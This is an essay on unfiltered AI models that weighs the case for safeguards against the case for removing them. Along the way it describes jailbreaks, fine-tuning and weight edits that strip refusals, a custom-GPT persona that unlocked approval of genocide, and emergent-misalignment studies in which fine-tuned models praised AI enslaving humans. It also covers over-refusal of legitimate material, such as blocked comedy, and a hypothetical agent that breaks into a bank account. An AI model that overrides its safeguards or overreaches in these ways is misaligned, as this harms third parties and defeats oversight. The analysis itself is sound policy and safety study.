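# Generative AI without an ethical filter: the debate over unfiltered models and misuse

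## What an ethical filter is and how a model comes to lack one

Generative AI models produce text, images, audio or computer code in response to requests. Most large companies that make them train the models to refuse some requests and add separate software that blocks others. The term *ethical filter* covers any measure that makes a model, or the service around it, refuse or block requests that its maker considers harmful or improper. An *unfiltered model* answers nearly everything, because its filter is absent, removed or switched off. Its makers often prefer the word "uncensored".

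People disagree about whether capable models should have filters. Some think adults should get answers from a model as freely as from a library. Others want the most dangerous models filtered and kept under their developers' control. Defenders of open publication would let anyone download a model and decide what it may answer. Still others would place fewer restrictions on vetted professionals than on the public.

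A *hosted model*, such as the one behind ChatGPT, runs on its provider's computers. Users reach it over the internet, so the provider can watch what they do and cut them off. With an *open-weight model*, anyone can download, run and modify the weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine the model's answers.

### Dual use, uplift and marginal risk

A video that shows how to open a door lock without the key helps both a tenant who has locked herself out and a burglar. Knowledge or tools that serve both good and bad ends are *dual use*. *Uplift* is how much better the burglar gets at breaking in with the video than without it. *Marginal risk* is the risk that one more such video adds when a hundred others already show the same trick, and it may be close to nothing even if the trick works well.

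In practice, writers blur uplift and marginal risk. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, combines the two by measuring uplift as how far a model takes an attacker beyond existing tools. Its example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a model had found the flaw before any other tool could, Anthropic would rate that as a serious gain for attackers, but a model that finds it today scores zero because every security scanner detects it.

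### The layers of a filter

Suppose a user asks how a specific, well-known piece of ransomware works. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment for the key. A student, a hospital technician cleaning up after an attack, and somebody who hopes to build a copy could all ask this question in the same words.

A filter can begin with the *training data*. A language model learns most of what it knows during pretraining, a long phase in which it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and the developer can remove documents from that text beforehand. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, did this for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it published in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company screened out harmful material, especially hazardous biology. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report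 in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that it also cut several biology datasets to about half their size.

The filtering has to use little computing power per document because there are hundreds of millions of documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a two-stage filter. The first stage searched for suspect keywords, and documents with two or more matches went to a small program trained to distinguish dangerous biology from ordinary biology. Over 90 percent of documents never reached the second stage, and the filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing as the training.

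None of this is likely to affect the ransomware question. OpenAI's screening mainly targeted biology, and removing everything about malicious software from the training data would make a model much less useful to programmers and defenders. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) gives coding as its example of this trade-off. So the model's training data still includes material about ransomware, and the model can explain it.

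*Refusal training* follows pretraining and teaches the model to decline certain requests. In one common method, people rate sample answers, and developers train the model further to produce answers like the ones rated well. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes one aim as a model that can discuss a sensitive topic and still distinguish discussion from an attempt to do damage. Such a model would explain in general terms how ransomware spreads and locks files, but refuse if the next message asked for working code. Because the model has little besides the conversation to go on, it may refuse a student who phrases a question clumsily or answer a criminal who has a good cover story.

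*Safety classifiers* are separate programs that scan the request, the answer or both during a conversation. Anthropic's can respond to a suspected attempt to create malware by adding instructions that steer the main model's reply, and in a narrow set of cases they stop the reply. With Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, Anthropic passes flagged requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to an older, weaker model and tells the user.

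Anthropic has published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should and should not catch. Writing, improving or debugging malware is "prohibited use". Anthropic considers it benign to take malware apart to see how it works or to describe cyberattacks at a high level. By that list, the classifiers should let the ransomware question through.

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it calls this band of requests the "safety margin". By October 2026, Anthropic's help pages were warning ordinary users that classifiers may interrupt malware analysis, while its *Cyber Verification Program* offered malware analysis to security workers who first prove who they are. This seems inconsistent with a list that classes reverse engineering as benign. Perhaps the classifiers allow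 general questions but block prolonged analysis of a live sample.

*Account monitoring* looks for patterns across a user's conversations. One question about ransomware does not justify action, but twenty individually innocent questions from the same account might together cover the parts of an attack. Anthropic summarises individual conversations and analyses the summaries by account, and it can then warn the user or close the account. For its strongest models, it also keeps all traffic for 30 days. The company sometimes acts without knowing what the user intended. *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, a Tom's Guide article relaying The New York Times, reports that in 2026 the company blocked several people whose work looked close to bioweapons research, though it could not establish that they meant to make a weapon.

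### What remains when the weights are public

On a hosted model, all of these layers can apply to the ransomware question. Classifiers and account monitoring run on the provider's computers, so they aren't included when a developer publishes the weights. Someone who downloads the model has neither unless they install a substitute, and no provider sees the ransomware question or the nineteen that follow it. OpenAI told businesses that use gpt-oss that they might have to build such protections themselves, and acknowledged that it can't revoke access to a model or add safeguards to it after release.

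The effects of refusal training are stored in a model's weights, so an unmodified copy of gpt-oss should decline to write ransomware, as OpenAI trained it to. But anyone who has a copy can change it by *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. O'Brien and colleagues note that existing safeguards consistently fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer.

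Filtering the training data is the safeguard that best resists tampering. Fine-tuning can restore knowledge that refusal training only suppressed, but if the model never learned the knowledge, an attacker has to supply it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text, and then attacking them with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biology text related to weapons. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much tampering as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining, and they did no worse on unrelated tests.

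These were small models, though, and the test consisted largely of multiple-choice questions. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. The researchers also suspect that the method suits precise knowledge found in few documents, not broad tendencies such as abusive language. It probably doesn't suit malware either, since writing malware mostly takes general programming skill.

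"Open-weight" describes who can hold a model, while "unfiltered" describes what it will answer. gpt-oss is open-weight but was released with a filter. The early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI examined before release was largely unfiltered, but the public could not download it. The two properties are linked in practice because once a model's weights are published, people outside the developer can remove its filter.

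### Four ways to be unfiltered

**Never filtered.** Every language model starts as a *base model*, which has been pretrained but not trained to refuse requests. Some developers publish base models for others to build on. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified over 11,000 unfiltered models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, counting base models together with models whose filters somebody had deliberately removed. The model they single out for its more than 19 million downloads is a general-purpose base model, and most people who downloaded it presumably wanted to build their own projects and had no interest in malware.

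Some models lose their filter after release, when someone alters a filtered open-weight model. Lin and colleagues found people retraining models on harmful material or on examples with the refusals removed. A newer, cheaper approach changes the weights directly. Other users then merge the unfiltered model with another or compress it to fit a smaller computer, and the resulting models usually lack a filter too.

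Developers sometimes switch the filter off themselves, partly to see how the model behaves without it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions a "helpful-only" version that exists during training and has no safeguards. It also explains that the company measured hacking skill with the filter off because, with it on, the classifiers fired so consistently that Fable 5.1 scored almost exactly like the older model that takes over when they fire. OpenAI went further with gpt-oss. It retrained the model in-house to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, as a determined attacker might, and did not release those versions.

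Developers also lift filters for chosen users. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. The public gets Fable, while only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted get direct access to Mythos. The system card at one point describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards, yet it also reports that the model refuses malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Anthropic seems to have removed the outer layers of safeguards and left the refusal training in place.

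The idea predates these products. In April 2023, Baker (2023) suggested in *ChatGPT Unbound* that trusted police and security agencies might use an unrestricted GPT-4 to find society's weak points before an enemy did. Baker, a former general counsel of the FBI, had noticed OpenAI's description of "GPT-4-early", a version without the later, fuller safety limits that could produce content useful for planning violence. He was also quite worried that governments would use such a tool against domestic opponents.

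A *jailbreak* is a way of wording or structuring requests to evade a model's filter, so that the model answers what it should refuse. The model does not change, so the next user meets the same filter. Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor one gets only into the safety margin, a narrow one unlocks some specific harmful behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of such behaviours.

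People can disagree sharply about how serious a jailbreak is. In June 2026 the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to point out a number of software flaws despite its filter, and imposed export controls. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. The company then tested weaker models and reported that many of them, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could find the same flaws. It concluded that the jailbreak had exposed no capability unique to its own model. This is an argument about marginal risk, and Anthropic had an obvious stake in the answer. The controls ended on June 30, by which time Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases but raises more false alarms in routine coding.

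### A short history, 2019 to 2026

Developers withheld language models to prevent misuse before they began training them to refuse harmful requests. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. GPT-2 had no refusal training, so the safeguard was to delay its release. OpenAI published larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

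In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, did close to the opposite of filtering when he fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model from 2021, on years of posts from the politics board of 4chan, a forum notorious for racist abuse. He then let bots running the new model, known as GPT-4chan, post thousands of messages on the board. Hugging Face cut off downloads of the model, and hundreds of researchers signed a letter condemning the experiment.

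ChatGPT made refusals familiar to the public at the end of 2022. By the spring of 2023, hobbyists were retraining descendants of Meta's LLaMA model on data without refusals and publishing them as "uncensored". In July, sellers began advertising WormGPT on criminal forums as a version of ChatGPT without scruples. The security company SlashNext tested it by requesting an email that would pressure an account manager into paying a fraudulent invoice, and found the result "remarkably persuasive", according to *WormGPT, an "ethics-free" text generator* (Nodar, 2023). One email, judged by a company that sells email protection, is weak evidence of danger. The tool's origin is more informative, because WormGPT ran on GPT-J, the same model that Kilcher had used, and Dan Shiebler of Abnormal Security noted in Nodar's article that criminals had probably been using GPT-J for years.

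GPT-J was much weaker than the hosted models of 2023, but the gap between open-weight and hosted models has since narrowed. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. By November of that year, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. In 2026 Chinese developers released open-weight models close to the frontier, including GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Anyone who removes the filter from one of these has a model nearly as capable as the best hosted ones.

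## The case for models without filters

Eric Hartford, a developer who publishes unfiltered models, set out an early defence of them in *Uncensored Models* (2023). At the time, hobbyists were training open-weight models on answers they had collected from ChatGPT. Those answers included refusals, so the new models learned to refuse too. Hartford thought the models had also picked up the values of American popular culture and a progressive political slant.

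Hartford wants unfiltered models to exist alongside filtered ones, for people who choose to run them. He calls it "unarguably a good thing" for popular public chatbots to resist dangerous questions, and he thinks OpenAI's filter is pretty good for general purposes.

Hartford then asked GPT-4 to explain why he was wrong, and published the exchange as *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*. GPT-4 generated five objections: people would misuse such models; extremist groups would get one too; an obedient answer may still be false; a toaster, one of Hartford's comparisons, has far less social reach than AI; and editing a training set can't settle an ethical question. When Hartford asked for the opposite case, GPT-4 generated arguments for punishing misuse, leaving extremists to the police, and letting users judge what is helpful. Hartford found something valid on both sides and called his own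 argument "stronger and, of course, correct". GPT-4 produced arguments for whichever side he requested, so neither set counts as a concession, but the objections are good.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular program for removing refusals from open-weight models, is more worried about power. In Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, he objects that very few companies decide what is acceptable. If only the powerful have unrestricted models, he thinks, they will stay powerful forever. He has some grounds for this, since developers do keep versions without safeguards for their own use. He is also preparing for sites such as Hugging Face to take unfiltered models down, and wants his program to remain available if they do.

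### The owner's computer

"It's my computer, it should do what I want," Hartford writes. His car drives where he wants and his knife cuts what he wants, so he sees no reason to argue with a program running on his own machine. The argument is strongest when the use is private. A woman who writes an erotic story with a model on her laptop takes nothing from anyone, and a refusal means a company's policy limits what she can do with her own property.

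However, this argument only covers computers that the user owns. Someone who uses ChatGPT sends requests to OpenAI's computers, and by Hartford's principle OpenAI may decide what those do. The principle therefore supports a company's right to filter the models it hosts about as strongly as it supports a user's right to run an unfiltered model at home. It also lets people alter their own copy of a model, but doesn't entitle them to have somebody supply an unfiltered one. Publishing the altered copy for strangers, as Hartford does, needs a further justification, because owning something doesn't permit every use of it.

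Venice.ai is a hosted service that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Erik Voorhees launched in 2024. It needs a different argument because its customers don't own the computers that run the models. It advertises private and uncensored AI, and says that it keeps conversations in the user's browser and not on its own servers. Voorhees appeals to freedom of thought. People tell these systems things they would tell nobody else, and he objects to companies recording and screening what they ask. This is a serious point about privacy, but a provider that keeps no records gives up account monitoring.

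### Whose values

Hartford thinks Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each deserve their own model. Under his proposal, which he calls "composable alignment," each group would add its own values to a model that follows instructions and refuses nothing. He argues that there is no single correct set of values, and that even if there were, it wouldn't have to be OpenAI's.

Existing filters lend some support to the case for unfiltered models. The free-speech scholar Jacob Mchangama and his team tried 268 prompts on popular models and found that the models often applied inconsistent standards, according to Big Think's *Even AI is self-censoring. Here's why that matters*. In a Time article excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Future of Censorship Is AI-Generated*, Mchangama and Jules White report that leading AI systems labeled Lenny Bruce's material "harmful". Bruce, an American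 stand-up comedian revered by later comedians, was convicted of obscenity in the 1960s for his routines. A filter that blocks his jokes enforces a standard that most Americans have since abandoned.

As more people get their information through a few models, whoever decides what those models may say gains more influence over what the public learns. In the *Digdeep Podcast* (2026) from MCML, a machine-learning research centre in Munich, Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann discuss how mechanisms meant to stop misinformation can also be used for censorship, including by governments.

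People with different values need different filters. Muslims who want a model that reflects their faith, for example, would presumably want it to decline some requests. Hartford treats the unfiltered model as a starting point for building such models, which is a reason to give it to developers but a weaker reason to give it to everyone else. Developers already have base models, although these need more training before they follow instructions.

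Moral cultures disagree about sex, blasphemy and politics, but they also overlap a good deal, and hardly any approve of helping strangers with nerve gas. The pluralist argument is therefore a strong objection to blocking Lenny Bruce but a weak one to blocking chemical weapons. Hartford also has no good answer to GPT-4's point about extremists. If "every demographic and interest group" deserves a model, a violent sect seems to deserve one too, and leaving the sect to the police assumes they will hear of it in time.

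### Tools and their users

Hartford ends his essay by telling readers that they are responsible for what they do with a model's output, just as they would be with a knife or a lighter. Weidmann agrees. He compares AI to a search engine and calls criminal use "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools". *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay published by the teaching and research group fast.ai, argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose device such as a computer or a pen will never cause harm. It warns that laws demanding such a guarantee from AI models might create an imbalance of power severe enough to destroy society.

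This argument works against anyone who demands a guarantee, but a safeguard can be worth having even if it doesn't prevent all misuse. Since 1994, for example, the United States has required disposable lighters, the kind of tool Hartford compares models to, to be hard for small children to operate, though adults can still use them to commit arson. GPT-4's defence of Hartford used cars, arguing that society allows driving even though some people drive badly, and makes rules and punishes those who break them. Cars are an odd choice because most countries also license drivers and register vehicles before anyone has done anything wrong.

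Holding users responsible also requires finding them, and nobody monitors a model on a home computer. Michigan Public reports that the Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, found someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack. The claim may have been a boast, but if it was true, the explosion might have been the first evidence of the misuse. The threat of prison also does little to deter someone who expects to die in the attack.

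Weidmann's search engine is a fair comparison for a model that only answers questions. Many models now also work as agents, which pursue a goal by running programs, sending messages and changing files on their own. If a landlord tells an agent to recover overdue rent, a model without refusal training might break into the tenant's bank account, where a model with it might stop short. A person using a knife chooses where to put it, but the landlord would not have chosen the break-in and would learn of it afterwards.

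*While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) mentions a string of real AI hacks, including an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. The law could still hold the landlord responsible, much as it holds people responsible for their dogs, but dog owners also have to obey leash laws. Hartford's principle that his computer should do what he wants is also a problem here, because an agent that commits a burglary on his behalf may not be doing what he wants.

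### Fiction, research and security work

Some people need material that filters block. Hartford gives the example of a novelist whose characters rape, torture and murder, as characters do in Game of Thrones. He also cites erotic roleplay, which is legal whether or not others approve, and curiosity. He says that wanting to know how a bomb works is completely different from building one.

Others want unfiltered models for professional reasons. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that they can help with cybersecurity research and with catching bad actors. Samuel Hunter, who directs academic research at a counterterrorism consortium in Nebraska, said that police might use one to simulate possible terrorist attacks. Both men worry about these models, which makes them more credible on the benefits than a vendor would be. Unfiltered models can also help with content moderation,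 because a platform training software to recognise death threats needs many examples, which a filtered model may refuse to write.

Perplexity, an AI search company, gave a more general reason when it released an unfiltered model in 2023. Watkins reports in *Perplexity's New Uncensored Model* that the company said its models put usefulness and versatility first, "without imposing moral judgments or limitations". Watkins accepted that heavy filtering had made OpenAI's models less useful. He also found that anyone could use Perplexity's model without logging in, and that it answered questions about driving a roommate to suicide, a use that is hard to defend as a service to scholarship.

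Newer companies sell to professionals. Wright describes a Palo Alto startup that launched a version of GLM-5.3 at the end of August 2026 with many of the usual safeguards removed, the same month the Chinese developer Z.ai published the original. The startup's website lists security testers, trust and safety teams, machine-learning researchers and defence contractors among its intended customers. The company promises "AI that does what you allow and nothing you don't" and offers software for setting limits and keeping audit records, which suggests that these customers want a filter they can control.

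A security company or a police force can prove who it is, so its needs justify special access for such organisations, but they don't obviously justify access for everyone. Novelists and curious people have no credentials to show, so their needs do favour a model that the general public can use. But a murder scene rarely needs working instructions, and a model could write freely about violence while withholding the few technical details that would make a real attack easier.

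### Mill and the corn-dealer

The arguments from ownership and free inquiry owe a lot to John Stuart Mill, whose *On Liberty* (1859) also shows their limits. According to Mill's harm principle, society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others, not for the adult's own physical or moral good. By this standard, society should leave alone the novelist, the erotic roleplayer, and the man who asks about the dangers of a drug he plans to take himself. Mill excluded children from the principle, however, and a model on a home computer can't reliably detect whether the user is a child.

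Mill defended the expression of opinion very broadly, but he made an exception for speech that incites violence. In his famous example, a newspaper should be free to print that corn-dealers starve the poor, but society may justly punish a man who says the same thing to an angry mob outside a corn-dealer's house.

A filter that blocks topics misses Mill's distinction between printing the opinion that grain merchants starve the poor and delivering it to an angry mob outside a merchant's house. A model that explains why poor people hated grain merchants does roughly what the newspaper does in Mill's example, whereas an agent that writes the placard, looks up the address and messages the crowd has taken part in the attack. But a model usually receives only text, which may not reveal that there is a mob.

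Dangerous instructions can cause harm without a mob, so Mill's discussion of poisons later in *On Liberty* fits them better than his mob example. He opposed banning poisons because they have useful purposes, and he thought that always requiring a doctor's certificate would make them too hard to get for legitimate uses. He preferred to have the seller record the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. That resembles a hosted model with account monitoring much more than an anonymous download or a service that keeps no conversations.

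Mill was writing about coercion, though, and a chatbot that declines a request doesn't coerce anyone. His principle applies more directly to a law against unfiltered models than to a company's choice to filter its own. He also feared the pressure of prevailing opinion, and Weidmann's complaint about a "stifling intellectual climate" reflects a similar concern. But Mill's argument doesn't go as far as calling every filter censorship. Full Fact's *Censorship, public safety and the limits of free speech* (2026) uses the word for Iran's internet blackout after recent protests, and contrasts that with the case of Grok, the xAI chatbot that people used to make sexualised fakes of real people without their consent. The harm principle protects those people as third parties.

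### Whether an unfiltered model is neutral

A model isn't necessarily neutral once its filter is removed. Hartford removed ChatGPT's refusals but kept most of its other answers, so his models presumably kept much of its outlook. He also removed answers he considered biased, and a reader commenting on his essay asked whether that would simply add his own bias in another direction. Perplexity's model may not have been free of moral judgments either. Watkins suspected that its training had discouraged racism, though he acknowledged that he might not have pushed it hard enough.

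Unfiltered models can also encourage a user's harmful plans, which a chemistry textbook doesn't do. Hunter told NPR that some have a "bubbly persona" and respond to a plan for a bomb by calling it a great idea. He worries about how this affects a lonely person whom nobody else is talking to. The models probably behave this way because developers train them to be agreeable as well as to refuse, and removing the refusals leaves the agreeableness in place. Kerns, in *The No*, sees the same thing in AI companion apps, whose makers avoid refusals because customers don't pay for a companion that pushes back.

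In *RogueGPT*, Buscemi and Proverbio (2024) report much worse behaviour than flattery. They used a ChatGPT feature that lets paying customers build their own version of the chatbot. They uploaded a document describing an invented moral code, under which each person pursues their own well-being and disregards everyone else's, and told the chatbot to give advice based on it. This took 158 words, according to the paper's title. They then tested the chatbot on scenarios ranging from petty theft to mass extermination.

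The altered chatbot approved of a hungry person stealing. In a preliminary test, it condemned Nazism when asked about Nazism, but supported the elimination of a whole people when the researchers substituted an imaginary population. Buscemi and Proverbio conclude that a generic placeholder can unlock behaviour the filter would otherwise prevent. This is a real weakness in the filter, but it isn't evidence that unfiltered models are selfish, because the selfishness came from the document. The method did not change the model's weights, so it is closer to a lasting jailbreak than to fine-tuning.

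*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley, Tan and colleagues, reports that training a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and received code with a security hole, without any warning. The examples contained nothing about morality, but the fine-tuned model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice, when asked open-ended questions on other subjects. It gave such answers about 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions, and the original GPT-4o never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples said they wanted insecure code for a security class. Bad code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, and the apparent intention to deceive seems to have mattered.

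*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) later reproduced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reported the effect in models that had never had safety training and showed that a few hundred harmless examples could largely undo it.

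A model that loses its refusals does not necessarily turn hostile. Betley and colleagues compared their insecure-code model with a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The compliant model accepted such requests far more often, but it rarely gave hostile answers to the open-ended questions. The insecure-code model gave hostile answers more often, even though it still refused most harmful requests. The tendency to refuse harmful requests therefore seems partly separate from the tendency to give hostile answers in these models, so a model that has only lost its refusals will probably help with an attack if asked but is less likely to suggest one.

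However, whether an unfiltered model behaves badly in other ways may depend on how its refusals were removed. The comparison model was trained on mostly harmless data. Lin and colleagues found that some people make unfiltered models by retraining existing ones on harmful material, which is closer to the bad medical advice that Turner and Soligo used. These models could plausibly pick up broader bad behaviour along with compliance, and people who download them may not easily be able to tell.

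## The case for filters and for keeping dangerous models closed

Hartford wants filtered and unfiltered models to exist side by side. His opponents answer that people who intend harm will simply choose the unfiltered ones. The Strategist's *Uncensored AI models pose an urgent risk to global security* (2025), an article from an Australian security think tank, warns that such models give people with little expertise the kind of help that once took a team of specialists. The argument for restricting a model runs roughly as follows:

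1. The model materially helps people do grave harm.
2. Some of the people who would use it intend such harm.
3. A filter, or keeping the weights closed, would stop some of them.
4. The benefits lost through the restriction are smaller than the harm it prevents.
5. Therefore, the developer ought to restrict the model.

Whether the model helps, whether malicious people would use it, and whether a restriction would stop them are empirical questions. Comparing the benefits with the harm is only partly empirical, because we cannot measure how much of novelists' wasted time is as bad as one death. The conclusion also assumes that developers should prevent harm that other people choose to do, which is a moral claim the list leaves out.

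A model has to be more dangerous to justify closing its weights than to justify adding a filter. A filter that blocks questions about nerve gas doesn't affect most users, but closing the weights stops everyone who wanted to study the model, adapt it or run it on private data.

### Mousepox and information hazards

This way of thinking comes largely from biology. In 2001, Australian scientists trying to develop a contagious contraceptive for mice engineered a mousepox virus that turned out to be far deadlier than the original. It killed all the vaccinated mice and 60 percent of the genetically resistant ones, according to *Dual-use decision making*. The scientists published their results, and others worried that someone might do the same to smallpox. Later that year, letters containing anthrax infected 22 people in the United States and killed five.

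In *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences* (2007), the philosophers Miller and Selgelid explain that dual use creates a dilemma for the scientist "because of the potential actions of others". They say biologists can judge whether the research might yield a dangerous pathogen, security experts whether anyone would turn it into a weapon, and public health experts how many people would fall ill or die. Multiplying the probability of the bad outcome by its severity gives a crude measure of the danger.

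Miller and Selgelid start with a presumption in favour of research. They consider free inquiry a human right that the right to life can override, and they think censoring a piece of research requires specific evidence about it. They also recommend looking for a third option, such as publishing a result without the details needed to repeat it. Similarly, a good filter lets a model explain why a virus is dangerous but stops it from helping anyone make the virus more dangerous. A journal can't withhold details as precisely, because every reader gets the same text.

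In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a *data hazard*. An *idea hazard* can be dangerous without such detail. For example, just learning that an atomic bomb is possible would help a competent physicist build one. An *attention hazard* arises when someone points out an especially effective way to do harm, even if the facts are already public.

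The best reply to the claim that a model only repeats what is on the internet is that it can create an attention hazard, which means it can draw attention to the most dangerous of many known options. An attacker may waste years on poor options, and a model that helps him rule them out is useful to him even if every fact it used is already public.

However, Bostrom does not recommend secrecy as a general policy. He thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because the benefits of information are so large. Suppression can also backfire. The British government's attempt to ban *Spycatcher*, a memoir Bostrom calls rather dull, made it a bestseller. He adds that secrecy has often served special interests, which is close to Weidmann's complaint about AI companies. So if an answer is an information hazard, that is a reason to examine it, but it doesn't show that a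 model should refuse to give it.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose several developers have equally capable models, and each wants to do what is best for the world. Each estimates whether publishing its weights would do more good than harm. If publication would be harmful, most will probably realise this and hold back. But some estimates will be too optimistic, and the harm can occur even if only one developer publishes.

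*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes this problem in general terms. If each of *k* agents has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful act to be beneficial, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. In one of the paper's examples, the agents' estimates are right on average and nobody is greedy or careless, but *p* is still about 16 percent. The chance that at least one agent acts is then about 50 percent with four agents, and would be 97 percent with twenty.

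Their historical examples include Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They could share their evidence, hold a vote, or demand a larger expected benefit before acting. In one version of the model, the only person able to act should do so whenever the benefit looks positive. If four people can act, each should act only if they estimate the benefit to be at least as large as the typical error in the estimates.

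The unilateralist's curse applies to people who remove filters as well as to developers, since one person can remove a model's filters and share the result with everyone. But the mathematical model of the curse fits AI imperfectly. Developers read much of the same research and may make the same mistakes, which weakens the curse because twenty developers with identical opinions are no more likely to act than one. They also earn money and prestige from releasing models, which probably encourages release even when their estimates are sound.

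Bostrom and colleagues admit that, under the principle, it seems Galileo should have obeyed the Church and Daniel Ellsberg should not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War. A forum post called *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises their concession that past experience may not favour conformity. Bostrom and colleagues suggest this could be because humanity was lucky, or because past societies suppressed dissent so heavily that a bias towards acting alone was useful.

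Ellsberg's case also raises the question of who should get a vote. His colleagues with security clearances would probably have voted against the leak, while many members of the public would have wanted it. A vote among AI developers would likewise exclude nearly everyone a release could help or harm. Still, astronomers could check Galileo's claims and would have dropped them if they were wrong, whereas Australia has never been able to get rid of its rabbits. Bostrom and his co-authors note that the curse is worse when an action can't be undone.

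### Published weights cannot be recalled

A developer can publish a closed model's weights later, but cannot take them back once they are published. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of open-weight risk. They work for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.3. Z.ai publishes weights itself, so the point comes partly from an open-weight developer and not only from companies that sell closed models.

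A company that hosts its own model can correct a mistake, as Anthropic did when it suspended Fable 5 and brought it back with a new classifier. If the weights had been public, Anthropic could have offered a corrected version, but an attacker would have had no reason to install it.

When a developer is unsure whether a model is safe, waiting is valuable because it is easier to reverse than publishing. Holding back a safe model for six months deprives the public of its benefits for that time, but the developer can still publish it afterwards. Publishing a dangerous model is a mistake that may last for as long as someone keeps a copy. The damage may end sooner, because defences improve and old models fall behind, but a model that can help someone spread a disease today will be able to give the same help in ten years.

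Developers are often unsure how dangerous a model is. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). That month, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A provider that hosts its own model can tighten safeguards later if it misjudges such a risk. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers of open-weight models should leave a wider margin of safety and take precautions at milder warning signs.

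*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes basing release decisions on demonstrated safety, and withholding or restricting models when there is a credible threat of misuse. But if Krueger is right, nobody can demonstrate that a capable model is safe, so a strict version of this rule would keep all capable models closed. A workable rule has to accept some risk and specify how much.

Although publication is irreversible, not everyone can use a published model. As Tse and colleagues point out, the largest open-weight models require a lot of computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so well-resourced groups are the main concern. Irreversibility is also a reason for caution only before publication. The Strategist's article concedes that removing unfiltered models from public sites is largely symbolic because copies reappear elsewhere, but it still calls on governments and companies to make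 access harder.

### Expected harm

A simple formula brings the empirical parts of the argument together:

**Expected added harm = *N* × *m* × Δ*p* × *H***

*N* is the number of people who use the model, and *m* is the share of them who intend a grave harm. Δ*p* (read "delta p") is how much higher such a person's chance of success is with the model than without it. *H* is the harm that one success would cause.

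In an invented example, ten million people use a model, and one in a million of them wants to cause a mass-casualty attack, which makes ten people. The model raises each one's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, adding an average of 0.01 successful attacks. If an attack would kill a million people, the expected number of added deaths is 10,000.

That figure averages two very different outcomes. The model has about a 99 percent chance of leading to no attack and about a 1 percent chance of leading to a million deaths. A developer could release several such models, see no attacks, and wrongly conclude that they were harmless.

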